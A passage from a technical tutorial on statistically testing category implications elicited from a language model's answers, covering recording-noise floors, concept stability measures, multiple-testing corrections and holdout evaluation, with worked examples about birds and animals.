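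Take an implication a → b that holds without exception. Attribute a is true of 5 per cent of inputs, b is true of 30 per cent of the inputs without a, and each recorded answer is wrong independently 2 per cent of the time. For 100,000 inputs the expected counts are:

| Attributes the input really has | Inputs | Recorded with a | Of these, recorded without b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 5,000 | 4,900 | 98.0 |
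| b only | 28,500 | 570 | 11.4 |
| neither | 66,500 | 1,330 | 1,303.4 |
| total | 100,000 | 6,800 | 1,412.8 |

The model answers "yes" to a on 6,800 inputs, or 6.8 per cent of the total. Of these, 1,412.8, or about 20.8 per cent, look like counterexamples to the rule, although it has none. Only 98 of these apparent counterexamples come from inputs that really have a. The other 93 per cent come from inputs without a that were counted because the model wrongly answered "yes". The rule doesn't apply to those inputs, and most of them lack b.

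For the general formula, let p be the share of inputs with a and q the share with b among inputs without a. Let f_a and m_a be the false-positive and false-negative rates for a, and f_b and m_b those for b. The share of recorded premises that are false is

w = (1 − p) f_a / [p (1 − m_a) + (1 − p) f_a]

A correctly recorded premise looks like a counterexample only when the recording misses b, which happens at rate m_b. A falsely recorded premise looks like one if the input has b and the recording misses it, or if the input lacks b and the recording shows this correctly. Hence

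noise floor = (1 − w) m_b + w [q m_b + (1 − q)(1 − f_b)]

In the example w is 1,900/6,800, or 0.279, and the floor is 0.721 × 0.02 + 0.279 × 0.692 = 0.208.

With the same error rates and the same q, the floor rises steeply as the premise becomes rarer:

| Inputs with a | Recorded premises that are false | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 8% | 7.1% |
| 5% | 28% | 20.8% |
| 1% | 67% | 47.0% |
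| 0.1% | 95% | 66.1% |

In the last row the recorded violation rate of a perfect rule is close to 69.2 per cent, the rate at which inputs without a appear to lack b. A test at this error rate could hardly distinguish the rule from no connection. The effect of errors depends on how the premise's false-positive rate compares with its frequency. An error rate of 2 per cent does little harm when half of all inputs have a, but when one in a thousand does, most inputs recorded as having a do not have it. Canonical bases often have premises with several attributes, which few inputs satisfy. However, wrongly recording an input as satisfying such a premise usually takes more than one wrong answer, or an input that already has most of the attributes.

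The floor also depends on how common the conclusion is. If 90 per cent of the inputs without a had b, the floor in the main example would be only 4.7 per cent, because most inputs falsely recorded as having a would satisfy the rule by chance.

The shares p and q need correcting because they come from the recorded table, which is noisy. If an attribute is recorded for a share r of inputs, it is really present in a share (r − f) / (1 − f − m). For a, this gives (0.068 − 0.02) / 0.96 = 0.05. Applying the same correction to b among the inputs recorded without a gives a q of 30.1 per cent, close enough to the true 30.

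The formula assumes that errors on a and b are independent. Borderline inputs can break this assumption, since the model may be unsure both whether the toy kite is a bird and whether it is an animal. A direct estimate avoids the assumption by using one answer per cell, all from a single run, for the inputs whose usual answers obey the implication. Among those that get a "yes" for a in that run, it counts how many appear to violate the implication by getting a "no" for b.

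Because false premises account for most of the floor, the remedy that needs the fewest extra questions is to ask about the premise again wherever the first answer was "yes". In the example this adds 6,800 questions to the original 200,000. Keeping only the inputs with a second "yes" leaves about 4,802 real premises and 38 false ones, and the floor falls from 20.8 to 2.5 per cent. The second question must cover every recorded premise. Rechecking only the apparent counterexamples would remove false premises that broke the rule but keep those that happened to fit it, making the rule look more accurate than it is.

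### When a majority vote helps

A majority of three answers is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong. If each answer independently has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 0.12 per cent of the time, and the noise floor in the example drops to 1.7 per cent.

Suppose instead that half of the errors repeat, so that the answer is wrong every time in 1 per cent of cells and the remaining errors are random. A single answer is still wrong 2 per cent of the time, as before. But a vote of three now lowers the floor only to 12.3 per cent, and no number of further votes can lower it below 12.0. Asking again would not reveal the repeated errors, because the answers in those cells always agree.

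Errors can repeat because the program that reads the answers misreads them, for example by treating "No doubt about it" as a "no". They can also repeat because an input is ambiguous. With "crane", a question about feathers suggests the bird and a question about steel suggests the machine, so the row describes something that is both. Voting across wordings catches an error only if the other wordings don't share it. Fixing the "crane" error requires changing the input itself.

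Voting cell by cell can also create a violation that no run contained. Take the rule flies + lays eggs → bird and the input "griffin", and suppose three runs give these rows:

| Run | flies | lays eggs | bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × | × | × |
| 2 | × | | |
| 3 | | × | |
| majority | × | × | |

Each run obeys the rule, but the majority row breaks it. This can't happen when the premise is a single attribute a, the conclusion is b, and the number of runs is odd, because every run with a also has b, so a majority for a is also a majority for b. With longer premises, the experimenter should check whether any individual run breaks the rule before counting a violation.

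### Stability of a concept

Noise also damages the lattice. Kuznetsov and Makhalova (2016), in *On interestingness measures of formal concepts*, note that even a small noise rate can make the number of concepts grow exponentially. Klimushkin, Obiedkov and Roth (2010), in *Approaches to the Selection of Relevant Concepts*, address this problem with several measures for picking out the concepts worth keeping. The best known measure, *stability*, is older. For a concept with extent A and intent B it is

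stability = (number of subsets of A whose shared attributes are exactly B) / 2^|A|

where |A| is the number of inputs in A. Equivalently, stability is the chance that the category survives if each of its inputs stays in the table with probability one half.

In the six-row animal table, the concept of egg-laying animals contains eagle, penguin and trout. Every subset that includes the trout shares exactly "animal" and "lays eggs". Without the trout, only birds remain, and they share more attributes. Four of the eight subsets include the trout, so the concept's stability is 0.5. Adding a cod with the same row as the trout would raise it to 0.75, since 12 of the 16 subsets would then include at least one of the two fish.

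The concept that contains only the eagle has a stability of 1, which is misleading. The eagle has every attribute, and the empty set of inputs shares every attribute by convention, so both subsets of the concept's inputs count towards its stability. High stability at the bottom of a lattice may therefore be uninformative.

Exact computation is #P-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known. But the next more specific concepts below a concept give bounds on its stability. A subset of A fails to reproduce B exactly when it lies wholly inside one of these smaller extents. If Δ is the number of inputs that the smaller extent leaves out, a random subset lies inside it with probability 2^(−Δ). Therefore

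1 − Σ 2^(−Δ) ≤ stability ≤ 1 − 2^(−Δ_min)

where the sum runs over the next concepts down and Δ_min is the smallest Δ. The concept "animal" has four inputs and two such concepts below it, egg-laying animals (Δ = 1) and flying animals (Δ = 2). The bounds are 1 − 3/4 = 0.25 and 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, and the exact value is 6/16 = 0.375. If the closest smaller concept leaves out twenty inputs, the upper bound is practically 1, and the lower bound is too unless there are a great many concepts just below.

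For *robustness*, the chance of keeping each input can be any value r. "Egg-laying animal" survives whenever the trout is kept, so its robustness is r. "Animal" survives if the bat and at least one of the penguin and trout are kept, so its robustness is r [1 − (1 − r)²], which is 0.375 at r = 0.5 and 0.891 at r = 0.9. Kuznetsov and Makhalova prove that stability always equals robustness at r = 0.5.

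### Concept probability and separation

A real category with few inputs usually has low stability. *Concept probability* is meant to avoid this bias. It measures how likely the set B would be to appear as an intent in a random table with the same number of rows, n, if the attributes were independent and kept their observed frequencies. With p_m for the frequency of attribute m, and p_B for the product of the frequencies of the attributes in B,

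concept probability = Σ C(n, k) p_B^k (1 − p_B)^(n−k) Π (1 − p_m^k)

Here k is the number of inputs that have every attribute in B, and the sum runs over k from 0 to n. The product runs over the attributes outside B, and each factor is the chance that those k inputs don't all have the attribute.

For the four attributes of the bird concept (bird, animal, feathers, lays eggs), p_B is 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/27. The only other attribute is "flies", with a frequency of 1/2, so the sum simplifies to 1 − (1 − 1/54)^6, or about 0.11. The sum for egg-laying animals is 0.52. Chance alone would produce the bird category in about one in nine such tables and the egg-laying animals category in about half, so a low value counts in a category's favour.

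*Separation* compares the crosses inside a concept with all the crosses in its rows and columns:

separation = |A| |B| / (crosses in the rows of A + crosses in the columns of B − |A| |B|)

The bird concept covers 2 × 4 = 8 crosses. Its rows contain 9 crosses and its columns contain 11, so the separation is 8 / (9 + 11 − 8) = 0.67.

| Intent | Inputs | Stability | Concept probability | Separation |
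|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 4 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| animal, lays eggs | 3 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| animal, flies | 2 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| bird, animal, feathers, lays eggs | 2 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

Stability doesn't distinguish the last three categories. The birds do better on the other two measures, because their attributes occur together far more often than they would if they were independent.

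### Concepts that tolerate missing crosses

A *fault-tolerant concept* may have a few gaps in its block of crosses. One common definition lets each input lack at most a fixed number of the concept's attributes, and each attribute be missing from at most a fixed number of its inputs. Another requires a minimum density, which is the number of crosses in the block divided by |A| |B|.

If a run misses the penguin's cross for "animal", the implication bird → animal has a counterexample, and the lattice grows from seven concepts to eight. The block of eagle and penguin with the four bird attributes still has 7 of its 8 crosses, so a definition of a concept that allows one missing cross per row and column restores the lost category.

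In the undamaged table, however, eagle, penguin, trout and bat also fill 7 of the 8 cells for "animal" and "lays eggs", so the same definition counts the bat as an egg-laying animal. The gap in the first block is a recording error, while the gap in the second is a fact about the model. We can't distinguish them by density, but we can by asking the model about the empty cell repeatedly, at least when the error is random.

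Attempts to repair a noisy table from its own regularities face the same limit. *Recovering noisy contexts with probabilistic formal concepts* (Martynovich and Vityaev, 2016) reports only moderate precision and recall on several datasets, including a toy dataset with 2, 3 or 5 per cent random noise.

### How well the measures find the original concepts

Kuznetsov and Makhalova tested many such measures on five tables. Three had 300 objects and 6 attributes, one had 400 objects and 4 attributes, and the last, a fragment of a standard mushroom dataset, had 500 objects and 14 attributes. They changed each cell with a fixed probability, computed the lattice of the noisy table, and marked the concepts that had existed in the clean table. For each measure they calculated the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen original concept scores higher than a randomly chosen artefact. Guessing gives an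 AUC of 0.5.

The shape of the original lattice mattered more than the amount of noise. Separation and three measures based on conditional probabilities scored highest on some tables but varied widely, and one of the three, category feature collocation, ranged from 0.67 to 0.95. Robustness gave the steadiest results at r = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and at r = 0.5 it is identical to stability. The quick estimates of stability picked out most original concepts, with an AUC above 0.7, but got worse as noise increased because they depend on neighbouring concepts that may themselves be artefacts. Measures based on the similarity of a concept's members did little better than guessing.

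Exact stability or robustness is therefore a reasonable default, with separation as a second check. But the noise in these experiments was independent from cell to cell, which is easier to handle than correlated noise.

Stability describes what happens to a category when one removes or redraws recorded inputs. According to *Scalable Estimates of Concept Stability*, a concept that is highly stable in one sample is likely to be highly stable in others from the same population. A systematic error also persists across samples. Suppose one wording makes the model deny that birds are animals, and the table contains twenty flightless birds with the row "bird, feathers, lays eggs". The category with exactly these attributes disappears only if all twenty are removed, so its stability is at least 1 − 2^(−20), or 0.999999. It would appear in every large sample taken with that wording, but might disappear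 under another wording. Low stability is not a reason to discard a category either. *On mining complex sequential data by means of FCA and pattern structures* (2015) points out that unstable concepts can contain important information, and a rare category may be the most interesting one for someone studying a model.

### Wordings as experts who contradict one another

When different wordings get different answers, one can merge the answers into a single table or keep a separate table for each wording. Felde and Stumme (2022), in *Attribute Exploration with Multiple Contradicting Partial Experts*, argue for separate tables. Merging incompatible answers loses information and introduces artefacts, as happened with the griffin's majority row. Their experts are people with different views of a subject, but a wording or a complete run of the model can be treated as an expert too.

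They call an implication *shared* if it holds in the view of every expert in the group. When the tables are complete, stacking them gives each input one row per wording, and the shared implications are those that hold in the stacked table. The robin then has three rows, and its row under the second wording is enough to rule out bird → animal as a shared implication.

One has to compare everything that follows from each expert's list, because comparing the lists rule by rule would miss some shared implications. Suppose the first wording yields feathers → bird and bird → animal, while the second yields feathers → lays eggs and lays eggs → animal. The lists have no rule in common, yet feathers → animal follows from both.

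Felde and Stumme also let experts answer "I do not know". Their procedure then adds an artificial counterexample, which keeps the implication out of the shared set. This is useful for rare premises. If no input receives both "flies" and "lays eggs" under some wording, counting that wording as undecided avoids treating untested rules as confirmed.

Their framework also requires each expert to hold a single consistent view. A model whose answers change at random meets this condition only if the software stores the first answer to each question and reuses it. Even then, treating each run as an expert would be far too strict. In the worked example of the noise floor, one run over 1,000 inputs produces about 14 false counterexamples to an implication that holds exactly, so the first run would eliminate the implication.

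It makes more sense to take a vote among the repeated answers to each wording and then treat the wordings as the experts. With seven independent answers per cell, five wordings and 1,000 inputs would produce only about 0.02 false counterexamples to the same rule on average. The rule would survive about 98 times in 100, provided the errors are independent and no wording introduces errors of its own.

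The implications that drop out are still worth recording, along with the wordings that support them. Felde and Stumme keep a similar record for experts, using a second formal context whose rows are implications and whose columns are experts. Its concept lattice groups the implications by which experts accept them. They suggest looking first at implications that most experts accept and only a few reject, at those with only artificial counterexamples, and at cells on which experts disagree. They leave resolving conflicts to a separate step. For a model, that step can begin with new wordings. If bird → animal fails only under the second of three wordings, trying a fourth and a fifth will help show whether the problem is in the second wording or in the model's category of animals.

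## Measuring violation rates on new inputs, one implication or many

After settling the cut-offs and the wordings, the experimenter takes the held-out inputs on which the premise holds, the *premise cases*, and counts how many of them lack the conclusion. The result depends heavily on where the inputs came from, and testing a hundred implications will produce some bad results by chance alone.

### Where the inputs come from

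A rule's violation rate depends on the distribution of inputs used to measure it. Suppose a model recognises 1,000 kinds of bird. Fifty common kinds make up 98 per cent of the mentions of birds in ordinary text, and the model fails to call them animals 0.1 per cent of the time. For the 950 rare kinds, it fails 10 per cent of the time. On a sample of ordinary text, the violation rate of bird → animal is 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 10, or about 0.3 per cent. On a catalogue that lists every kind once, it is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 10, or about 9.5 per cent. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, the rule passes on the ordinary text but fails on the catalogue.

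Both figures are correct, but neither means much without the distribution of inputs behind it. The first predicts how often the rule will fail in ordinary use, and the second measures how much of the model's bird category the rule covers. The catalogue is probably better for studying the categories themselves, because ordinary text gives nearly all the weight to a few familiar birds.

Only inputs that satisfy the premise affect the violation rate, so another option is to select for them. If 2 per cent of inputs satisfy the premise, getting 300 of them takes about 15,000 random inputs on average, or about 16,500 for a 95 per cent chance of getting at least 300. For a one-attribute premise and conclusion, asking the premise question about the whole pool and the conclusion question only where the answer was "yes" takes about 15,300 questions instead of 30,000, plus the repeat questions that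 remove false premises. The violation rate stays the same because the selection uses only the premise.

Writing new inputs to fit the premise is riskier. A language model asked to list 300 birds will probably favour typical ones, which are the least likely to break a rule. A field guide lists actual birds, so it omits toy kites even if the model treats them as birds. Oversampling rare kinds is fine if the experimenter weights each group's violation rate by that group's share of the target distribution and adds up the results. The simple interval below then applies within each group but not to the weighted total.

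The inputs should also be independent of each other. If 300 sentences mention only ten kinds of bird and the model mislabels the emu, about thirty violations may come from a single mistake. It is better to draw one sentence per kind, or to count kinds instead of sentences.

### Leaks from the elicitation

If the oracle was consistent, the rows from exploration obey the finished list by construction, so mixing them into the test lowers the violation rate. Three violations among 200 new premise cases give a rate of 1.5 per cent, but adding 100 premise cases from exploration lowers it to 1.0 per cent.

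Near-copies of the elicitation inputs cause the same problem but are harder to notice. If "eagle" was in the elicitation, then "eagles" and "a golden eagle" are hardly new. The experimenter should therefore set aside whole kinds of input, not individual strings, before the elicitation starts. If the model served as its own oracle, the experimenter should also get the test inputs from another source, because a model that didn't produce "butterfly" during the elicitation may not produce it during the test.

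If a tester weakens a rule because of a violation, the inputs that prompted the change become part of the elicitation data, so the tester needs a fresh sample to test the new version.

### Premises that never occur

Borchmann (2013), in *Exploration by Confidence*, sets the confidence of an implication to 1 if no row satisfies its premise. This is convenient for the algebra, because an implication then holds in a table exactly when its confidence is 1. But software that follows the convention will give a rule about flying egg-layers a confidence of 1 on a sample that contains no flying egg-layers. The report should list such rules as untested and show, beside every rate, the number of cases that satisfy the premise.

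If none of 15,000 inputs drawn at random from a distribution satisfies a rule's premise, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.02 per cent of inputs from that distribution satisfy it. The rule then hardly matters for that distribution, though it may still matter for another.

### An exact interval for the rate

Let n be the number of premise cases and x the number of violations among them. If the inputs are an independent sample, x has a binomial distribution, which gives exact limits for the true rate. The upper limit u is the rate at which x or fewer violations would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

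Σ C(n, i) u^i (1 − u)^(n−i) = 0.05, with i running from 0 to x

The lower limit solves the same equation with i running from x to n. Each limit is wrong at most 5 per cent of the time, so the two together form a 90 per cent interval. For a 95 per cent interval, 0.025 replaces 0.05.

If none of n premise cases violates the implication, the 95 per cent upper limit u on the violation rate satisfies (1 − u)^n = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent at this confidence level takes 299 cases without a violation, since 0.99^299 is about 0.0495 and 0.99^298 is just over 0.05.

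| Premise cases, no violations | Upper limit for the rate | Random inputs needed at 2% premise support |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 250 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,500 |
| 59 | 5.0% | 2,950 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 14,950 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 149,750 |

A spotless record over thirty cases is thus compatible with a rule that fails one time in eleven.

A few violations don't rule out a low rate, but more cases are then needed to establish it. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 473 cases if one of them is a violation, 628 if two are, and 773 if three are. The tester has to choose the number of cases in advance. Suppose someone tests 299 cases, finds one violation, and adds another 174 to reach 473. If the true rate is exactly 1 per cent, this plan wrongly certifies the rule 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5, because the rule can pass at either 299 cases or 473.

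These limits apply to the recorded violation rate, which includes recording errors. In the earlier example, asking about the premise twice lowered the noise floor to 2.5 per cent, so no sample would be large enough to certify a violation rate below 1 per cent for that rule without better recording.

### Below the tolerance, above it, or neither

There are two things one might want to show about a rule. To certify it, the tester assumes that the rate is at or above the tolerance and looks for a result too clean to fit that assumption. To reject it, the tester assumes that the rate is at or below the tolerance and looks for too many violations. With a tolerance of 1 per cent and 300 premise cases, the limits are as follows:

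| Violations in 300 | Lower limit | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.99% | below the tolerance |
| 1 | 0.02% | 1.57% | undecided |
| 3 | 0.27% | 2.56% | undecided |
| 6 | 0.87% | 3.9% | undecided |
| 7 | 1.10% | 4.3% | above the tolerance |

With one to six violations, the test neither certifies nor rejects a rule, so the result doesn't justify keeping or discarding it, even at either end of that range.

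Such undecided results are common at this sample size. If the true rate is 0.5 per cent, half the tolerance, the chance of getting 300 clean cases is only 22 per cent. If it is 2 per cent, twice the tolerance, the chance of seven or more violations is 39 per cent. Larger samples help whether the true rate is below or above the tolerance. For example, a rule with a true rate of 0.1 per cent passes the 299-case test 74 per cent of the time, but passes a test that allows two violations in 628 cases 97 per cent of the time.

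### When the conclusion is common anyway

An implication can have a low violation rate just because its conclusion is true of almost every input. If the inputs come from a catalogue of zoo exhibits and 98 per cent of them have the attribute "animal", then "the name contains the letter r" → animal will have a violation rate of about 2 per cent, even though the premise has no bearing on the conclusion.

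A rule can have high confidence even though its conclusion is less common among rows with the premise than it is overall. A rule with 97 per cent confidence is a negative dependency of this kind if 98 per cent of all rows have the conclusion. Association-rule mining traditionally keeps every rule whose support and confidence exceed fixed minimums. Hämäläinen and Webb (2017), in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*, report that when this method is applied to Covtype, a standard benchmark table, the top 197,183,686 rules are all negative dependencies.

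The usual correction is *lift*, the confidence divided by the share of all inputs that have the conclusion. A lift of 1 means the premise and conclusion are independent, and a lower value means they are negatively dependent. A related measure, *leverage*, is the rule's support minus the support it would have under independence.

Lift has two weaknesses as a measure of implications. First, it is the same for an implication and its converse. In the seven-row animal table, lays eggs → animal has no violations and its converse fails for one animal in five, yet both have a lift of 1.4. Second, lift cannot exceed 1 divided by the proportion of inputs that have the conclusion. If 98 per cent of inputs have it, a rule with no violations has a lift of 1/0.98, or about 1.02, which is close to the value of 1 that indicates independence.

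Dividing the violation rate by the share of all inputs that lack the conclusion avoids both problems. The ratio is 0 for a perfect rule and 1 for an irrelevant premise. It is 0 for lays eggs → animal and (1/5)/(3/7), or 0.47, for the converse. Its reciprocal is called *conviction* in association-rule mining. The ratio depends on the conclusion's overall frequency, so an experimenter who asks about the conclusion only on inputs where the premise holds also needs a few hundred random inputs.

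There can also be too few premise cases to show any connection. In *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining*, Liu, Zhang and Wong (2011) consider 1,000 records, half of which have the conclusion. Five records have the premise, and all five have the conclusion. Fisher's exact test, which computes how often chance would produce a result at least this extreme, gives a p-value of 0.062, about the probability that five coin tosses all land the same way. The rule has a confidence of 1, but its p-value is just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

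A rule with a lift of 1 can still be true. If the model treats every input as an animal, then it treats every bird as one, and the implication from bird to animal holds. But it would hold equally for any other category, so it isn't evidence that the model has placed one category inside another.

### Testing 141 implications at once

Suppose an elicited list has 141 implications, all within the tolerance, and each is tested for rejection at the 5 per cent level. On average, up to 141 × 0.05, or about seven, will fail by chance, and "repairing" them would make the list worse. The average is often lower. With 300 premise cases and a threshold of seven violations, a rule with a violation rate of exactly 1 per cent fails 3.3 per cent of the time, so the list would have at most 4.6 false rejections on average.

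The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5 per cent significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false rejection below 5 per cent. With 141 tests, each rejection needs a p-value of at most 0.05/141, or 0.00035, and the threshold rises from seven violations in 300 to eleven. The higher threshold reduces power. A rule with a true violation rate of 2 per cent reaches eleven violations only about 4 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for seven.

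Certifying many rules also takes more cases per rule. To certify all 141 below 1 per cent with a Bonferroni correction, each rule needs n clean cases such that 0.99^n ≤ 0.05/141, and the smallest such n is 791. This is less than three times the uncorrected 299, because the number of cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. If 2 per cent of random inputs satisfy a rule's premise, getting 791 cases takes about 39,550 random inputs, but the same inputs can be used to test every rule on the list.

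Most testers will want to publish a list of the rules that passed, and they need the correction to do so. They don't need it if they will certify either the whole list or none of it. Webb (2007), in *Discovering Significant Patterns*, points out that no correction is necessary when a pattern must pass every one of several tests, and the same reasoning applies here. If the claim "all 141 rates are below 1 per cent" is false, at least one rule has a rate of 1 per cent or more, and that rule has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. So 299 clean cases per rule are enough for the all-or-nothing claim. But a single violation of any rule prevents certification, and even if every true rate were 0.1 per cent, all 141 rules would be extremely unlikely to pass unless they shared most of their cases.

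### Bonferroni, Holm and the false discovery rate

The *Holm procedure* gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni but can accept more results. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, compares the first with 0.05/n, the second with 0.05/(n − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold, accepting the results before it. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* finds the largest k for which the k-th lowest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/n and accepts the first k results. It controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false results among those accepted, so a long list of accepted results may include some false ones.

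These five rules have no violations, and each is tested against a tolerance of 1 per cent. Each rule's p-value is 0.99^n, where n is now the number of premise cases.

| Premise cases | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.0024 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 450 | 0.0109 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 400 | 0.0180 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 340 | 0.0328 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
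| 250 | 0.0811 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni certifies one rule, Holm two, and Benjamini–Hochberg four.

With 141 rules, Holm's method helps only if some rules have more cases than others. If all have the same number of clean cases, their p-values are equal, and the first comparison still requires 791 clean cases per rule. Benjamini–Hochberg would certify all 141 rules with 299 clean cases each, because it certifies every rule when the largest p-value is at most 0.05.

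Liu and colleagues prefer to limit the chance of any false result when a study should be definitive, and to control the false discovery rate when it is exploratory. This suggests using both approaches on an elicited hierarchy. Certification should use Holm's method, because one false implication can undermine every implication derived from it. Benjamini–Hochberg is enough for listing suspicious rules to examine by hand, since a few false alarms only waste some time.

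### Overlapping premises

Tests of rules on the same list are rarely independent. Every input that satisfies the premise of "animal + flies + lays eggs → bird, feathers" also satisfies the premise of "lays eggs → animal". Rules with the same conclusion also fail together. If a wording makes the model deny that penguins are animals, it violates every rule whose premise fits penguins and whose conclusion includes "animal".

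Overlap doesn't change the average number of false rejections, but it makes them cluster. A tester may find none in most samples and thirty in an unlucky one, rather than about seven every time. Thirty rejections might therefore have a single cause, so it is worth checking how many different inputs produced them.

Bonferroni and Holm remain valid under any dependence, but are stricter than necessary when tests overlap. The standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg covers independent tests and certain kinds of positive dependence. For correlated tests on holdout data, Webb recommends a method that allows for the correlation, and cites Benjamini and Yekutieli, whose version divides the Benjamini–Hochberg limits by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, where n is the number of tests. For 141 tests the divisor is about 5.5, and 469 clean cases per rule would be enough if every rule had the same number.

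### Webb's holdout evaluation

Webb studied rules that a program finds by searching a table, not rules that an oracle confirms. Such a search considers so many candidates that some will look good by chance. To address this, he splits the data in half, searches for rules in the exploratory half, and tests them on the holdout half, correcting only for the number of rules tested. The alternative, which he calls *direct adjustment*, uses all the data for both searching and testing but corrects for every rule that the search could have considered.

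His first experiment used 100 tables, each with 10,000 records and 100 yes-or-no variables filled by the equivalent of coin tosses, so every rule in them was spurious. His program searched each table for the 1,000 rules with the highest leverage. It found 1,000 in every table, even when each rule had to pass a significance test at the uncorrected 5 per cent level. Some had a confidence of 0.618, compared with the 0.5 expected by chance. Direct adjustment lowered the p-value limit to about 4 × 10^(−12) to allow for 12.3 billion possible rules. Neither it nor holdout evaluation accepted any rules.

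The next two experiments planted real rules in synthetic data, 40 in the first and 83 in the second. Each experiment compared many settings over a total of 24,500 runs. False discoveries occurred in 124 runs of the first and 238 of the second, or about 0.5 and 1.0 per cent, well under the permitted 5 per cent. They came in clusters, with 293 false discoveries in the 124 affected runs of the first experiment.

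Missed rules were much more common. The 83 rules were subtle, since even the strongest effect raised one variable's frequency only from 48 to 80 per cent, and only when four other variables were all present. With 1,000 records, the methods found almost none of the rules. With 64,000, the best method found about 82 on average. Webb stresses that his methods do not bound the risk of missing a true rule, so when there are few data, failing the test is weak evidence against a rule.

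On ten real datasets, the uncorrected search again found far more rules than the corrected methods accepted. For an insurance dataset with 5,822 records, it found more than 100,000 rules with up to four conditions, after removing those with redundant conditions. The most powerful of the corrected methods accepted 78. Holdout evaluation found the most rules on seven of the datasets and direct adjustment on three. Holdout did better as the number of possible rules grew, and it also benefited from a preliminary significance test that kept weak candidates out of the holdout stage. Webb split the data evenly throughout, but suggests that reserving most of it for the holdout stage might work better.

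The argument for testing on separate inputs also applies to elicited hierarchies. With 25 attributes, as in Xiong and Staab's animal table, there are 2^50 possible implications, about 10^15. If someone reads a list of implications off a random sample of rows and tests it on the same rows, a Bonferroni correction for all possible implications would require 3,747 cases without a violation for each rule. Testing 141 rules on new inputs requires 791 for each. A list from exploration can't be tested on its own rows even with the larger correction, because the oracle chose those rows as counterexamples and they are not a random sample.

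Webb's significance test, however, doesn't fit a canonical basis without changes. It accepts a rule only if the rule is *productive*, meaning that every condition in its premise raises the confidence. This excludes rules such as "pregnant and female → oedema", where "female" adds nothing to "pregnant". Premises in a canonical basis contain such attributes by design, like "animal" in animal + flies + lays eggs. The test would reject a good rule for this reason, so the experimenter should either shorten the premise first or skip the test. Webb notes that both of his methods work with other hypothesis tests, including a test for a minimum level of confidence, which is the one to use for implications.

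### Later refinements

Some later methods recover part of the statistical power lost to a correction. *Layered Critical Values* investigates giving different areas of the search space different p-value limits instead of dividing the 5 per cent equally. This can also help with an elicited list. If 20 of the 141 rules have rare premises, the tester can reserve half of the 5 per cent for them. Each then needs 666 clean cases instead of 791. Each of the other 121 rules needs 845, which is little trouble where premise cases are plentiful. The tester has to fix the shares before looking at any conclusions.

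Another refinement, due to Tarone, leaves out rules with too few premise cases to pass. A rule with 200 premise cases cannot reach a p-value below 0.99^200, or 0.13, even with no violations. It therefore cannot be falsely certified at the 5 per cent level and needn't count towards the correction. Suppose 81 of the 141 rules have at least 736 premise cases and the other 60 have fewer. The tester can then divide the 5 per cent level by 81 instead of 141, and 736 cases without a violation are enough to certify a rule. The other 60 should be reported as untestable at this sample size.

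Liu and colleagues compared direct adjustment and holdout evaluation with a *permutation* method, which had the highest power of the three but needed a lot of computation. It shuffles the conclusion column many times, each time recomputing every p-value and recording the lowest. The p-value limit is set so that the lowest p-value falls below it in only 5 per cent of the shuffles. Because the premise columns stay intact, the method accounts for overlap between premises, which Bonferroni does not. But shuffling produces data in which premise and conclusion are unrelated, rather than data with a violation rate of 1 per cent. The method can therefore test whether a rule does better than chance, which is also what lift measures, but not whether its violation rate is within the tolerance.

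### Exploration by confidence

If exceptions are expected, one could allow for them during the elicitation. Borchmann's *exploration by confidence* does this for tables with occasional wrong entries. Ordinary exploration never proposes an implication that fails in the initial table, so one bad row can hide a true rule from the expert. Borchmann's version also proposes implications that fail in the initial table, provided their confidence there is at least some threshold c. The expert still confirms each proposal or gives a counterexample. A counterexample eliminates the implications it violates but doesn't affect confidence, which is calculated from the initial table alone.

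The threshold has no effect on small tables. An implication with at least one exception can reach a confidence of c only if at least 1/(1 − c) rows satisfy its premise, which is 10 rows for c = 0.9 and 100 for c = 0.99. With fewer rows, the procedure proposes only implications without exceptions. When rules are chained, two that each just reach the threshold can together imply a rule that falls short of it.

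An implication accepted in this way has a high confidence in the initial table and the expert's approval, but it still needs a test on separate inputs. The confidence is a single number without an interval, and it comes from the same rows that led the procedure to propose the rule. If rules have a true violation rate of 15 per cent and 20 premise rows each, about 40 per cent of them will have two violations or fewer and so reach a threshold of 0.9. Those rules will look better in the initial table than they are, but on new inputs they will fail 15 per cent of the time on average. As in ordinary exploration, rules whose premise never occurs in the initial table depend on the expert's approval alone.

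The expert's approval also means something different when the rules are about a model. Borchmann treats exceptions in the initial table as errors that the expert can overrule. If the table records a model's answers, an exception may instead be a real counterexample, like the toy kite, and an expert who answers from knowledge of birds will overrule it too. Borchmann calls the method heuristic and "a first step", whose results could serve as background knowledge for an ordinary exploration that starts from an empty table. That exploration would rely on the same expert, so measuring how often the model breaks the rules would still require new inputs.

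## Searching for counterexamples automatically

If one premise case in 1,000 breaks a rule, a random sample of 300 has about a 26 per cent chance of containing a violation. A search can do better by picking or building inputs that seem likely to break the rule. A single confirmed counterexample shows that the rule has exceptions, but measuring how often it fails requires a random sample.

### The search loop

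For one implication, the loop has six steps:

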